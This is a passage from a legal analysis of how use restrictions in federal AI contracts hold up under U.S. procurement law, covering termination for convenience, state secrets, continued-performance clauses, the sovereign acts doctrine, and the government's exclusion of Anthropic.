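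The Ninth Circuit addressed a similar problem in *MDY Industries, LLC v. Blizzard Entertainment, Inc.* (2010), where World of Warcraft players had used automated software in breach of the game's terms. The court held that breaking a licence condition is infringement only if the breach is connected to one of the copyright owner's exclusive rights, such as the right to copy. The Federal Circuit does not have to follow that decision, but the reasoning would be a serious obstacle to a claim about bulk monitoring, where the objection is to what the agency does with the messages and not to any copying of the model.

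A developer has a stronger claim if the model runs on the government's own servers, because it could argue that the government's permission to store and run copies of the model ended when the forbidden use began. It would still have to show that copyright protects the model's parameters, which are numbers set by an automated training process, as well as the code around them. Any award might also be small. In *4DD*, the trial court awarded nothing for the temporary copies a computer makes in memory when it runs a program.

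The developer must also register its copyright properly before it sues. Bitmanagement applied only nine days before it sued, which was enough. HEALTHeSTATE lost its copyright claim because it knowingly submitted inaccurate copies of its code with its applications.

Cloud deployment therefore weakens a copyright claim, although it gives the developer better evidence for a contract claim. A developer whose model runs on government servers may, like 4DD, have to prove misuse from the government's records.

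### Claims about classified use

Those records may be secret. The state secrets privilege lets the government withhold evidence from a lawsuit if disclosure would endanger national security. The head of the responsible department must formally claim the privilege, and a judge must accept it. Classification alone doesn't justify the privilege, but courts defer considerably to the government on military matters.

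The leading case on secrecy in government contracts involved the A-12, which would have been the first carrier-based stealth aircraft. As Trope recounts, the Pentagon terminated General Dynamics and McDonnell Douglas's contract for default in 1991, and the Navy then demanded the return of about $1.35 billion. The companies answered that the government had caused their delays by withholding what it knew about stealth technology. The courts could not examine that defence without exposing military secrets.

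In *General Dynamics Corp. v. United States* (2011), the Supreme Court unanimously held that when secrecy prevents a court from deciding a contractor's plausible defence, the court should leave the parties where they were on the day they filed suit. The courts would therefore neither return the Navy's $1.35 billion nor award the companies the further money they wanted. The Court reasoned that both sides knew the contract involved secret technology and had accepted the risk that a court might be unable to resolve a dispute.

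The rule can protect a vendor that has already been paid. Suppose the developer's software blocked a classified task, and the agency then withheld $1 million from the reseller and demanded back another $2 million it had already paid. The reseller argues in its defence that the contract forbade the task. If it had enough evidence to make that defence plausible but secrecy prevented a full trial, it would probably keep the $2 million and never collect the $1 million.

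Secrecy is more damaging to a vendor that wants compensation for misuse. The vendor has to prove what the agency did, and will probably lose for lack of proof if the evidence is privileged. In *General Dynamics*, the Court left the parties where they were, but it limited that decision to contractors' defences. The same outcome here would let the government keep the benefit of the use and pay nothing more.

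Secrecy may be less of an obstacle to a request for a declaration than to a claim for damages. A court could read an unclassified contract and decide whether its ban on bulk monitoring covers incidental messages, without learning whose messages an agency had searched. But the court can rule only if there is a live dispute. If the government refuses to confirm that any such search has taken place or is planned, the vendor may have no unclassified evidence that the dispute is real.

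## Ending or changing the contract

A vendor that makes a claim over a broken use restriction may soon lose the contract, because an agency can end almost any federal contract early through termination for convenience, without paying for lost profit. This gives the agency a fairly cheap way out of a restriction it no longer wants, while the vendor has a much weaker right to end the contract.

### What the agency pays for ending early

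Agencies buy most AI as a commercial product. The current clause for commercial contracts, which appears in the Department of Energy's *RFO Parts 12 and 52 Model Deviation Text* (2026), lets the government end all or part of the contract "for its sole convenience". The contractor must then stop work immediately. The agency pays the percentage of the contract price that matches the percentage of work done, plus reasonable charges that the contractor can show resulted from the termination. It does not pay for costs the contractor could reasonably have avoided.

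The standard clause for other fixed-price contracts is *Termination for Convenience of the Government (Fixed-Price)* (2012). The contracting officer must determine that ending the work is "in the Government's interest", which is an easy standard to meet. The agency pays the contract price for services it has accepted, the contractor's costs plus a fair profit for unfinished work, and reasonable settlement expenses, such as legal and accounting costs. The contractor has a year to submit its settlement proposal. A rule proposed in June 2026 would cut that to 90 days, according to Inside Government Contracts' *FAR Council Proposes 90-Day Deadline for Termination Settlement Proposals* (2026), but would not directly affect commercial contracts.

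Neither clause pays for profit on work the contractor never did. *FAR Overhaul*, the government's rewritten rules for noncommercial terminations, expressly excludes that profit. The Federal Circuit explained the reason in *Maxima Corporation v. United States* (1988). After the Civil War, the government wanted to stop war production quickly without paying for weapons it no longer needed. After the Second World War, it extended the practice to peacetime purchases so that contractors would bear some of the risk of an unexpected change. Courts consider the policy important enough to read the clause into contracts that omit it, as in the Fort Polk case.

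Suppose the agency in the invented example ends the contract five months into the $12 million year. Supplying the model costs the reseller $700,000 a month, so it expects a monthly profit of $300,000. Of the $4.9 million it would have spent over the remaining seven months, it has already committed $300,000 to computing that it cannot cancel or resell.

| | Termination for convenience | Breach of contract |
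|---|---|---|
| Five months of service | $5.0 million | $5.0 million |
| Computing the reseller cannot cancel | $0.3 million | $0.3 million |
| Expected profit on the other seven months | Nothing | $2.1 million |
| Total | $5.3 million | $7.4 million |

The agency saves $2.1 million if its exit counts as a termination for convenience rather than a breach. The noncommercial clause would produce a similar total, because the agency accepted the five months of service at the contract price.

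The developer has no direct claim to any of this money. Under *FAR Overhaul*, subcontractors have no contract rights against the government when it terminates the main contract. Those rules do not govern commercial purchases, but the result is the same because the developer has no contract with the government. If the reseller promised the developer a full year's fees and kept no right to cancel, it may owe the developer money that it can't recover from the agency.

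An agency can also terminate for cause if the contractor fails to perform. It might do so if the developer's software blocked requests that the agency thought the contract allowed. The contractor then gets nothing for services the agency has not accepted, and may owe damages. But if the agency is wrong, the commercial clause converts the termination into one for convenience, which the Congressional Research Service (2015) describes as the typical treatment of an improper default termination. The reseller might therefore not recover the $2.1 million even if it proved that the block was justified.

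### From *Torncello* to *Krygoski*

Courts once tried to limit the power to cases where circumstances had changed since the parties signed. In *Torncello v. United States* (1982), the Navy hired Soledad Enterprises to maintain the grounds of six housing projects for a year. The contract included pest control, and Soledad claimed that the Navy had promised it all of that work, but the Navy gave it none. Holland & Knight (2010) says the Navy used its own staff to save money. According to LexPlug's *Torncello v. United States*, the Navy already knew about this cheaper option when it awarded the contract.

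The Court of Claims held that the Navy could not use the termination clause to escape its obligation. Otherwise, the Navy could have broken its promise to buy from Soledad at no cost, which would have made the promise worthless. The court read the clause as applying only when circumstances or expectations changed after the award, and the Navy had known about the cheaper option from the start.

The Federal Circuit narrowed this rule in *Krygoski Construction Company, Inc. v. United States* (1996). The Army Corps of Engineers had hired Krygoski for a demolition job and then found more asbestos than it had expected. This raised the cost by over 33%, according to Quimbee's *Krygoski Construction Company, Inc. v. United States*. The Corps terminated the contract and held a new competition for work that included the extra asbestos. Krygoski bid $1.2 million and came sixth. The winner bid $443,200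 and eventually received $542,861.60.

The trial court awarded Krygoski about $1.4 million because it thought circumstances had changed too little to justify the termination under *Torncello*. The Federal Circuit reversed. It limited *Torncello* to cases where an agency makes a contract with no intention of keeping it. In other cases, a contractor must show that the agency acted in bad faith or clearly abused its discretion.

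Both tests favour the government. To prove bad faith, a contractor needs what courts call "well-nigh irrefragable proof" (proof that is almost impossible to refute) that officials specifically intended to injure it. A contractor can sometimes prove abuse of discretion without showing hostility. Courts consider, among other things, whether the official had a reasonable basis for the decision and whether the decision broke a statute or regulation. An agency that can point to a changed need will usually pass.

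### Turning a breach into a termination afterwards

The Navy did not formally terminate Soledad's pest control work before the dispute. The Armed Services Board excused the Navy's failure to order pest control by treating it as a "constructive" termination, one that the law assumes although nobody announced it. *Torncello* records that the contract's short termination clause paid only for services already provided. The Navy had ordered no pest control, so the board awarded nothing for it.

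The board was following older cases. In *Nesbitt v. United States* (1965), the Court of Claims had held that the termination clause limited a contractor's recovery even if the government never invoked it. In *Torncello*, the court rejected that excuse on the Navy's facts but did not abolish constructive termination. In *Maxima*, the Federal Circuit limited the theory by refusing to let an agency use it to get money back after the contract had been completed.

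The theory would do little to help an agency that broke a use restriction. Courts developed it for cases in which the government bought less than it had promised, and a judge could assume that the agency ended part of the purchase when it stopped ordering. The agency in the example kept using the model, and for more than the contract allowed. If a court assumed that the contract had ended when the monitoring began, the agency would have had no contractual right to use the model at all during those three months.

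### The USAID terminations

A lawsuit is now testing the limits on termination on a much larger scale. Between February and April 2025, the U.S. Agency for International Development (USAID) ended its contracts with about 1,200 individual contractors. One of them, Andrea Danziger, sued in the Court of Federal Claims, and three others later joined as named plaintiffs. They said that the administration had ended their contracts in bad faith while dismantling the agency.

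The government asked Judge Tapp to dismiss the case. It argued that the contractors had not alleged any personal hostility by the contracting officers who signed the notices, and that deciding to shrink an agency was different from deciding to end a particular contract. It also said it had already paid the costs due on termination.

Judge Tapp refused on 10 April 2026 in *Danziger v. United States* (2026). The complaint quoted officials' public attacks on USAID, including Elon Musk's statement that it was "a criminal organization", and the judge thought such statements might be enough to show bad faith. He rejected the idea that an official's misconduct is immune because superiors ordered it. Payment of the termination costs did not settle the matter either, because a contractor can also recover breach damages if the government improperly terminates its contract.

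Morgan Lewis' *Gov Con Update* treats the ruling as a reminder that courts will review terminations, particularly when an agency ends many contracts without considering each one. But the judge decided only that the allegations were plausible. The contractors still have to meet the demanding standard of proof, and insults aimed at an agency may not show intent to injure the people who worked for it.

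On 7 May, in a second *Danziger* opinion (2026), the judge allowed the case to continue as a class action and identified bad faith and abuse of discretion as questions common to the whole class. By mid-July the case had reached discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Danziger v. United States*. The court had not ruled on whether USAID acted in bad faith.

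Other contractors have got past early motions to dismiss. Bloomberg Law's *Sand Point Can Claim Animus Caused Army Corps Order Termination* (2026) describes a company that lost part of a $33 million order to renovate barracks. The court allowed it to argue that the Army Corps had failed to follow proper procedure and that this showed the stated reason for the termination was a pretext. Law360's *Trump Admin Can't Dodge Claims Over Slashed Foreign Aid* reports that a federal judge in Washington, D.C., let 15 claims proceed and dismissed three in a suit that seeks to stop mass terminations of foreign aid grants and contracts.

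### Ending a contract because of a safety term

Suppose the reseller in the example complains about the monitoring in the fifth month, and the agency terminates the contract a week later. The timing looks suspicious, but the reseller would probably still lose. The agency can say that it now needs a model without the ban. That is an ordinary reason to change suppliers, and officials can have it without wanting to hurt the company that insists on the ban.

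The reseller would need evidence that the explanation was false or that officials wanted to punish it. An email proposing to make an example of the company would be strong evidence, as would a decision to buy the same model, with the same ban, from another reseller. If the reseller could show that the agency had planned the monitoring before signing and never meant to respect the ban, it could also invoke what remains of *Torncello*. After *Danziger*, it could at least argue that orders from senior officials do not excuse a contracting officer. It might separately claim retaliation for protected speech, but that claim would rest on the Constitution, not the termination clause.

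Even a contractor that proved bad faith would normally receive money rather than get its contract back. In the example, it would recover $2.1 million, minus the cost of a lawsuit that depends on showing what officials were thinking. A cautious agency could avoid the dispute by waiting out the other seven months and declining to renew. It would then owe no termination payment and would rarely have to defend its reasons.

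### The vendor's duty to keep performing

A vendor that discovers a breach may want to cut off the agency's access. In an ordinary private contract, one side can stop performing if the other commits a serious enough breach. The commercial clause in the Department of Energy text instead requires the contractor to "proceed diligently with performance" until the final resolution of any dispute arising under the contract. Officials may adapt the clause's termination and changes paragraphs to customary commercial practice, but not its disputes paragraph, which contains this duty. A vendor therefore has more room to negotiate what the agency pays for ending the contract early than its own right to stop performing.

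The clause's wording gives the reseller a narrow argument for stopping work during a dispute over misuse of a model. The clause sends disputes "arising under or relating to" the contract through the claims procedure, but it requires continued work only during disputes "arising under" it. Federal procurement rules have traditionally used "arising under" for claims that another contract clause can resolve, such as a request for a price adjustment. No standard clause provides a remedy for misuse of a model, so the reseller could argue that its complaint only "relates to" the contract.

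GSA closes that gap for commercial licences. Its *Contract Terms and Conditions* (2023), still in GSA's acquisition manual in June 2026, adds a "Continued performance" term to the vendor's licence. The supplier or licensor may not "unilaterally revoke, terminate or suspend" the government's rights except as the contract allows. If it believes the agency has breached the licence, it must keep performing while it pursues a claim. The term overrides anything inconsistent in the licence, so a developer whose usage policy lets it suspend customers for misuse can't rely on that policy to suspend a federal agency. The Environmental Protection Agency uses the same language in its own *Contract Terms and Conditions* (2021).

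A developer that never agreed to GSA's continued-performance term might still cut off the reseller under their separate agreement. The reseller could then no longer supply the agency, which could send it a notice to fix the problem and then terminate the contract for cause. The contracting officer would also have to report the termination to a federal database on contractor performance, where it could count against the reseller in later competitions. A careful reseller would therefore insist that the developer accept the term too.

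#### When a vendor may stop

The developer's right to suspend service is clearest when the government contract itself grants it. GSA's term allows a suspension that the contract permits, so the reseller and the agency could agree that the developer may block bulk monitoring as soon as its software detects it. The order or the schedule of services should state this right, because GSA's term overrides a conflicting right in the licence.

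Without such a right, a contractor has to rely on the ordinary rule about serious breaches. Courts accept that a contractor may sometimes stop work, most clearly when the government goes a long time without paying. A broken use restriction is harder to judge. The reseller could say that the ban was central to the deal and that the developer would never have supplied the model without it. The agency would answer that it paid every bill on time. The reseller has to decide whether to stop before any judge rules, and if it stops without the right to, it is in default. If it waits too long after learning of the breach, it may lose the right to stop over that breach, though not necessarily its claim for damages.

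The vendor can also leave when the contract expires. But many federal contracts give the agency options to extend the term, and a vendor generally cannot refuse a valid option. The FDA's contract for Avue's software, for example, included four optional years. A developer worried about misuse should prefer short terms without options.

#### OpenAI's claim that it could terminate

OpenAI says that, "as with any contract", it could terminate its Pentagon agreement if the government violated the terms. This would be misleading for an ordinary federal purchase, because the disputes clause would usually require OpenAI to keep performing the contract and make a claim. But it may be accurate for OpenAI's agreement, which much of the reporting suggests is an other transaction agreement. Tillipman points out that under that type of agreement, OpenAI would have whatever termination rights it negotiated.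 The contract language that OpenAI published contains no termination clause.

Unlike Anthropic with Claude Gov, OpenAI could physically switch off access, but a threat to do so may be hard to carry out. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that military commanders depended so heavily on Claude that the administration would use "government powers" to keep it until a replacement was ready if Anthropic told them to stop using it. Those powers might include the Defense Production Act, which Hegseth had already threatened to invoke.

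Termination is also a blunt response to a single forbidden use. Tillipman notes that it withdraws the technology completely, even from work the vendor supports, and that the misuse has already happened by then. If the developer in the example cut off the agency after three months, the monitoring would stop, but the agency would keep any summaries of residents' messages that the model had produced. Any compensation would have to come from a separate claim.

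### Deleting a restriction from a contract in force

An agency that wants to keep the model but drop the ban may try to change the contract. Under the commercial clause, both sides must agree to any change in writing. Public Contracting Institute's *May the Clause Be With You 2024 Episode II* (2024) identifies this as the only changes clause in the FAR that gives the government no unilateral power. The agency in the example therefore cannot delete the ban on bulk monitoring by sending the reseller a notice. Likewise, under GSA's terms, a vendor cannot add a new restriction on government use after the award without a signed modification.

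Safety restrictions are less secure in noncommercial contracts, where the changes clause typically lets the contracting officer order certain changes within the contract's general scope. The contractor has to comply and ask for a price adjustment. An agency might use that power to add message monitoring to the description of the services. The contractor could reply that the clause covers changes to the contractor's work, not to the ban on what the customer may do with the result. It could also argue that monitoring residents is too different from sorting complaints to fall within the contract's scope, and that the order is therefore a breach.

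An agency cannot easily use its power to terminate "any part" of a commercial contract to cancel the ban alone. The termination clause requires the contractor to stop work and the agency to pay for the percentage completed, which makes sense for a service but not for a limit on the customer. If an agency could cancel its own duties this way, it would not need to seek the contractor's agreement to a change.

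The agency can still make agreement a condition of keeping the contract. The government recently took this approach with an unrelated clause on diversity programmes. According to Morgan Lewis, the government told agencies to make every effort to add the clause to existing contracts by 24 July 2026. If a contractor declined, the contracting officer could consider whether the contract still met the agency's needs, and might then terminate it for convenience. An agency could seek an any-lawful-use term in the same way, and Pentagon officials could cite Hegseth's policy as their reason for ending contracts with vendors that refused.

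In the example, the reseller would have to weigh the ban against $2.1 million of profit in the current year and any renewal. It did not write the ban and might well sign a modification. The modification would normally apply only from the date it took effect, so the reseller could still claim for the three months of monitoring unless it gave up that claim in the same document. If the contract is terminated instead, the reseller should reserve the claim in writing before signing any settlement.

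## When the government's acts as sovereign excuse a breach

If an agency cannot get a vendor to delete a restriction, Congress might authorise the forbidden use, or the President might order it. If the agency then breaks the restriction and the vendor sues, the government can raise two defences. Under the sovereign acts doctrine, the government as contractor is not liable when its own public and general acts prevent performance. Under the unmistakability doctrine, a contract surrenders sovereign power only in unmistakable terms. Neither defence is likely to excuse many breaches of use restrictions, because a law that permits a use rarely forces an agency to use a particular vendor's model for it.

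### The silk embargo

The sovereign acts doctrine dates from the 1860s. In *Jones v. United States* (1865), surveyors working for the Commissioner of Indian Affairs sued because the United States had hindered their work by withdrawing troops from Indian territories. The Court of Claims rejected the suit. As the Federal Circuit recounted in *Conner Bros. Construction v. Army* (2008), the court reasoned that the United States acts as both contractor and sovereign, and that a claimant who sues it as a contractor cannot recover for what it did as a sovereign. A private company that hired the surveyors would not have had to pay for a troop withdrawal, so the government did not have to either.

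The Supreme Court adopted this rule in *Horowitz v. United States* (1925). Horowitz bought silk from the Ordnance Department, and an official promised to ship it within a day or two of receiving instructions. Horowitz resold the silk to a New York company and, in February 1920, asked for shipment. But another federal agency, the Railroad Administration, had stopped freight shipments of silk. By the time the silk reached New York in March, the price had fallen and the buyer refused it. Horowitz lost $10,811.84. He could not recover it from the government because the embargo was a public and general act, which would also have kept a private seller from shipping by freight.

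A court now asks whether the government's act was public and general, and whether it made performance impossible in the sense that would excuse a private party. Contract law excuses a party when an unexpected event makes performance impracticable, unless the contract assigned that risk to the party. A party normally cannot rely on an obstacle it created. The sovereign acts doctrine lets the government rely on one created by its own public and general acts, but the government must still satisfy the other requirements of impossibility.

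### *United States v. Winstar*

The leading modern case on both doctrines came out of the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s. Savings and loan associations, or thrifts, take deposits and make home loans. Hundreds failed early in that decade because they had to pay depositors more interest than they earned on old mortgages. The federal agency that insured the deposits could not afford to close them all, so it encouraged healthy thrifts and outside investors to take over failed ones.

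A failed thrift's debts exceeded its assets. Regulators let the buyer record the shortfall as an asset called supervisory goodwill and count it towards the capital reserves that federal rules required. Without this treatment, most of the merged thrifts would have been insolvent under those rules from the start. In 1989 Congress tightened the rules and phased out the use of goodwill. Regulators seized and liquidated two thrifts that no longer had enough capital, and a third survived by raising private money. All three sued the government.

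In *United States v. Winstar Corp.* (1996), the Supreme Court ruled 7–2 that the government had breached its contracts and owed damages, but the majority split over the reasons. Justice Souter, writing for four justices, held that the unmistakability doctrine did not apply because the thrifts were not asking for an exemption from the new law. The government had agreed to bear the cost if the rules changed, and paying that cost left Congress free to change them. Souter explained that a taxpayer who claims a rebate under a promised tax exemption needs an unmistakable promise because the taxpayer is trying to block the power to tax, while a supplier that sells food to the army doesn't need one because it is not limiting any sovereign power.

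Souter and two other justices also thought the 1989 law was not public and general, because it had the substantial effect of releasing the government from its contracts. Members of Congress had debated that effect at length. Justice O'Connor did not join this part of the opinion, but she agreed that the government could not show impossibility. The parties could not have assumed that capital rules would stay the same, since the rules had changed three times in 1982 alone, and the contracts put the risk of a change on the government.

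Justice Scalia, writing for three justices, thought the unmistakability doctrine did apply. He objected that almost any contract can be described as an agreement to pay if something is not done. But he treated the doctrine as a commonsense presumption that governments do not usually promise to limit their powers, and he found the promise to the thrifts clear enough to overcome it. Chief Justice Rehnquist dissented and would have protected the government whenever it acted through general regulation, even if the regulation also served its own interests as a contractor.

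Because of this split, a vendor would be safer with a use restriction that satisfies Scalia's approach as well as Souter's, for example one that applies "even if a later law or policy permits the use". Following Souter, a vendor might argue that the unmistakability doctrine doesn't apply because the restriction leaves the government's powers intact and only makes the government pay for a breach, but five justices rejected that reasoning.

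### General acts and acts aimed at a contract

Since *Winstar*, the Federal Circuit has largely followed Souter's account of the sovereign acts doctrine, which distinguishes acts that affect a contract incidentally from acts aimed at the contract itself.

*Yankee Atomic Electric Company v. United States* (1997) concerned an electricity company that had bought uranium enrichment services from the government at fixed prices. Congress later found that cleaning up the old enrichment plants could cost more than $20 billion. In 1992 it funded the cleanup with a levy on utilities of up to $150 million a year and at least $330 million a year of public money. Yankee Atomic paid about $3 million and sued to get it back, arguing that the levy raised the price of services the government had already sold.

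The Federal Circuit upheld the levy. Congress had charged whichever utility finally used the enrichment services, including utilities that had bought them second-hand and had no contract with the government. A utility did not have to pay the levy on services it had resold. The court therefore saw the levy as a general tax. It also applied the unmistakability doctrine, because refunding Yankee Atomic would have had the same effect as a tax exemption. Under that doctrine, the court held that a fixed price for enrichment was not an unmistakable promise of no later tax. Judge Mayer dissented because he considered the levy a retroactive price increase, noting that 85% of it fell on utilities that had bought directly from the government.

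Congress acted much more narrowly in the dispute behind *Centex Corporation v. United States* (2005). In 1988 the Centex group took over four failed thrifts. The government agreed to reimburse losses on certain assets, and tax law let the group deduct those losses even though they were reimbursed. Officials had advertised this double benefit to potential buyers. In 1993 Congress retroactively removed the deduction through the Guarini amendment.

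The Federal Circuit upheld an award of about $28 million to Centex. The Guarini amendment affected a small group of government contracts, and Congress had passed it to make those contracts cheaper. "If the Guarini amendment was not targeted," the court wrote, "no legislation is targeted." The contract did not expressly guarantee the deduction, so the court relied on the implied duty of good faith, which forbids a party from destroying the benefits the other side reasonably expected.

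An order can be general even if it stops only one contractor's work. Conner Brothers was building a headquarters for the Army Rangers at Fort Benning, Georgia, at the time of the 11 September 2001 attacks. The Rangers' commander excluded the company from the site for 41 days while his troops prepared to deploy to Afghanistan, because its workers could see the preparations as they moved around the compound. Conner got extra time to finish the job, but not the $137,744 it claimed for the delay.

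The Federal Circuit upheld that result because the commander's order also kept out journalists and other civilians, served a security purpose unrelated to the contract, and gave the Army no financial advantage. Conner might have had a better argument under the doctrine of impossibility. The Army had promised that the buildings would be vacant during construction, so perhaps it had accepted the risk that an emergency would interrupt the work. But Conner had not made this argument before the board of contract appeals, so the court refused to consider it.

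Later disputes over COVID-19 restrictions at military bases had mixed results. The Armed Services Board awarded no money in two appeals, including one from a builder at Fort Drum, New York (Crowell & Moring, *"Drum" Roll*). In 2023, however, it rejected the defence in a case where the government had used temporary space that the contractor provided (Mondaq, *Government Cannot Rely On Sovereign Acts Defense To Claim For Costs*).

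The distinction between general and targeted acts has critics. Totman (2012), in *Let the Government Contract*, called then-recent Federal Circuit rulings on the doctrine "inconsistent and confusing" and argued that they had effectively added a test of officials' bad faith. Proving bad faith would be hard for a software vendor, which may see a new policy's text but not the discussions behind it.

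### *Hughes Communications v. United States*

A change in national policy can serve a broad public purpose and still leave the government liable. In December 1985 NASA agreed to use its "best efforts" to launch ten communications satellites for Hughes on the space shuttle. The agreement was to last until NASA had launched all ten or until 30 September 1994, whichever came first.

The shuttle Challenger exploded the next month, and NASA suspended flights until September 1988. NASA still planned to launch eight Hughes satellites by the 1994 deadline. But in August 1986 President Reagan announced that the shuttle would no longer carry commercial satellites. NASA's next schedule contained only payloads that needed the shuttle or served national security or foreign policy, and Hughes was not on it. Hughes turned to private rocket companies, some of which charged twice as much as NASA, and sued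 for $288.5 million in extra expenses, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Hughes Unit Sues NASA for Failure to Orbit Satellites*.

The trial court first ruled for the government because it considered the President's decision a sovereign act. The Federal Circuit reversed in *Hughes Communications Galaxy, Inc. v. United States* (1993), reasoning that government contracts routinely make the government pay for certain future events, and that such a term still binds the government if the event is its own sovereign act. The Supreme Court later quoted this reasoning in *Winstar*.

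The agreement included a list of launch priorities from 1982, but also a general clause subjecting it to United States law and policy. According to LexPlug's *Hughes Communications Galaxy, Inc. v. The United States*, the court held that the specific clause incorporating the 1982 list prevailed over the general one. NASA had therefore accepted the risk of a later change in policy. Hughes later relied on a more favourable policy from 1984, but NASA had no duty to follow it because the agreement did not mention it.

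Hughes then had to prove its loss. In *Hughes Communications Galaxy, Inc. v. United States* (2001), the Federal Circuit upheld an award of $102,680,625, or about $20.5 million for each of five satellites. The trial court had compared the costs of launching on private rockets and on the shuttle. It counted five satellites because technical problems after the accident would have prevented NASA from launching more by the deadline, even with its best efforts. Hughes had launched only three satellites of the agreed type on rockets, so the court used their average extra cost to estimate the extra cost of launching two newer substitutes.

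The agreement excluded lost revenue and profit, and the court refused to add interest. But the court did not let the government reduce the award by whatever Hughes had recovered from its customers through higher prices. The breach occurred when the President decided to exclude commercial satellites, not when NASA suspended flights after the accident.

Two other companies with shuttle agreements also won appeals. In *American Satellite Company v. United States* (1993), decided on the same day as the first Hughes appeal, the Federal Circuit partly reversed a ruling against American Satellite and noted that the company's agreement was identical to Hughes's in all relevant parts. The court later revived a claim over two more satellites in *New Valley Corporation v. United States*.

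### Paying for a breach and being barred from acting

Hughes and the thrifts won their cases, but Hughes's satellites did not return to the shuttle and the 1989 capital rules remained in force. Souter's opinion in *Winstar* quoted an older ruling that the government cannot bind itself never to use a sovereign power, but can agree to pay the contractor's extra costs if it does. A vendor that defeats a sovereign acts defence may therefore win damages while the government continues the use its contract forbids. Those damages may be small, because a fully paid software vendor may have no expense like Hughes's replacement launches.

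A successful defence excuses the government from paying for the breach but does not make the underlying act lawful. In the case about the Rangers' headquarters, the Federal Circuit said the issue was whether Conner or taxpayers should bear the cost, not whether the Army had authority to exclude the contractor.

English law has a comparable rule, from *Rederiaktiebolaget Amphitrite v. The King* (1921). During the First World War, British officials assured the Swedish owners of the *Amphitrite* that the ship could leave Britain again if at least 60% of its cargo was approved goods. Britain later refused to let it go, and the owners sued for damages. Mr Justice Rowlatt held that the assurance was not an enforceable contract, because the government could not limit its future executive action in matters that depended on the community's needs when it acted. He accepted that the government must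 keep its ordinary commercial contracts or pay damages. A vendor in Britain would therefore argue that its software licence is a commercial contract, and the government would argue that a promise about surveillance or weapons is not commercial.

### Four possible changes in law or policy

In *Horowitz*, the embargo prevented the government from shipping silk by freight. An agency that has accepted a use restriction can usually keep its promise just by not using the model in a certain way. It is therefore hard for the agency to prove that a change in law made keeping the promise impossible, even if the change is general.

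#### Congress authorises a surveillance programme

Suppose Congress passes a statute that lets agencies monitor residents' messages in bulk to detect fraud. The agency in the invented example starts using the developer's model for this monitoring, although its contract with the reseller forbids that use.

The agency would probably persuade a court that the statute is public and general, since Congress was concerned with fraud, not AI contracts. It would add that courts should not read a contract to limit an investigative power Congress has granted. The reseller would answer that Congress permitted the monitoring but did not require the agency to use this model. The agency could have bought another one. The parties also could hardly have assumed that such monitoring would never be lawful, because a use restriction matters only for lawful uses.

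The reseller would probably win on liability. The agency would have a much better defence if Congress had ordered it to begin monitoring by a certain date and no other product could do the job. The result would then depend on whether the contract made the government bear the risk of a new law. If the restriction expressly covered monitoring that a later statute permitted, the reseller would probably still win.

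#### The President orders agencies to ignore vendors' limits

Suppose the President orders every agency to treat vendors' use restrictions as having no effect. The government could argue the order is general because it covers all vendors and serves national security. It could also argue the order saves no money, a point the Federal Circuit made about the Army's order at Fort Benning.

But this order would do little except release the government from its own promises, so the sovereign acts defence would very probably fail. In a footnote in *Winstar*, Souter wrote that even a statute making all government contracts unenforceable would not give the government that defence. A presidential order limited to one kind of contract term should not either. The President could more safely tell agencies to renegotiate the restrictions or to terminate the contracts for convenience.

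#### The Defense Department revises its weapons directive

If the Pentagon changed Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, whether the change excused a breach would depend on how the contract described the limit. Suppose first that a contract bans any use of the model in fully autonomous weapons, and the department revises the directive to allow more of them. The directive covers weapons from many suppliers, so the department could plausibly call the change general. It could also argue that a software contract should not restrict how the military fights. The vendor would reply that the department can build whatever weapons the new directive allows, as long as it uses a different model in them. The department would probably be liable unless it had no alternative.

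The contract may instead require human control only where department policy does. If it means the policy as later amended, the department has probably not breached the contract. If it means the policy as it stood at signing, as OpenAI says its Pentagon agreement does, the vendor is in a position like that of Hughes, and the specific, dated policy would probably prevail over a general clause allowing all lawful uses.

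#### An order targets one vendor

Finally, suppose a senior official orders agencies to stop using one developer's model, and the agency in the example stops paying the reseller halfway through the year. The agency has not broken the use restriction, because it is no longer using the model, but it may have broken its promise to buy a year's service.

The government would rely on cases in which an order affected a single contractor for reasons unrelated to the contract. In one, described in the Federal Circuit's Fort Benning opinion, a contracting officer stopped a company's work after the Justice Department opened a criminal investigation into alleged fraud, and the court treated this as a sovereign act. The reseller would compare its case to those in which an agency changed its mind about a deal. The government lost one such case, also described in the opinion, after it cancelled a timber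 contract because it expected environmental damage.

The defence would therefore depend on why the government issued the order. It might well succeed if officials had evidence that foreign agents had tampered with the developer's software. It would probably fail if they issued the order because the developer insisted on its restrictions, since the government would then be trying to escape a contract term it disliked. The government cited national security when it excluded Anthropic, for example, but a court would have to examine the reasons behind that claim. In practice, the agency could avoid the question by terminating the contract for convenience.

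## Excluding a vendor that insists on its limits

An agency that dislikes a use restriction can also exclude the vendor that insists on it. After Anthropic refused the Pentagon's any-lawful-use term in February 2026, the government told every federal agency to stop using the company's products, formally labelled the company a national security risk, and tried to cut off its business with military contractors. Two federal courts reviewed these measures and reached opposite conclusions.

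### The orders and the two designations

President Trump posted his order on social media at 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, just over an hour before Hegseth's deadline. It took effect immediately, although agencies such as the Pentagon had six months to phase out the products. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during that period.

Hegseth posted his own order a little over an hour later. He directed his department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and added that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Read literally, this barred a firm selling boots to the Army from using Claude to do its accounts. The government later conceded that no statute allowed such a boycott, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, but Hegseth had not withdrawn it by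 late August.

Many agencies complied within hours. GSA suspended Anthropic's models on its shared AI platform, and the agency that oversees nuclear weapons issued stop-work orders. More than 100 businesses also contacted Anthropic with concerns, and one partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the FDA. Anthropic estimated that if the measures lasted, it would lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and related clients, and several billion dollars of revenue in 2026.

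On 3 March Hegseth made the formal designation under two statutes. Section 3252 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code covers the Pentagon's national security systems. Any agency head can use the other, section 4713 of Title 41, which is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Year of the original law | 2010 | 2018 |
| Who may pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
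| What that person may do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Notice to the supplier | The statute does not require it in advance | Required in advance, unless national security makes the matter urgent |
| Court that reviewed the designation | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit, which has exclusive jurisdiction |
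| Result | Set aside on 27 August 2026 | Upheld on 25 September 2026 |

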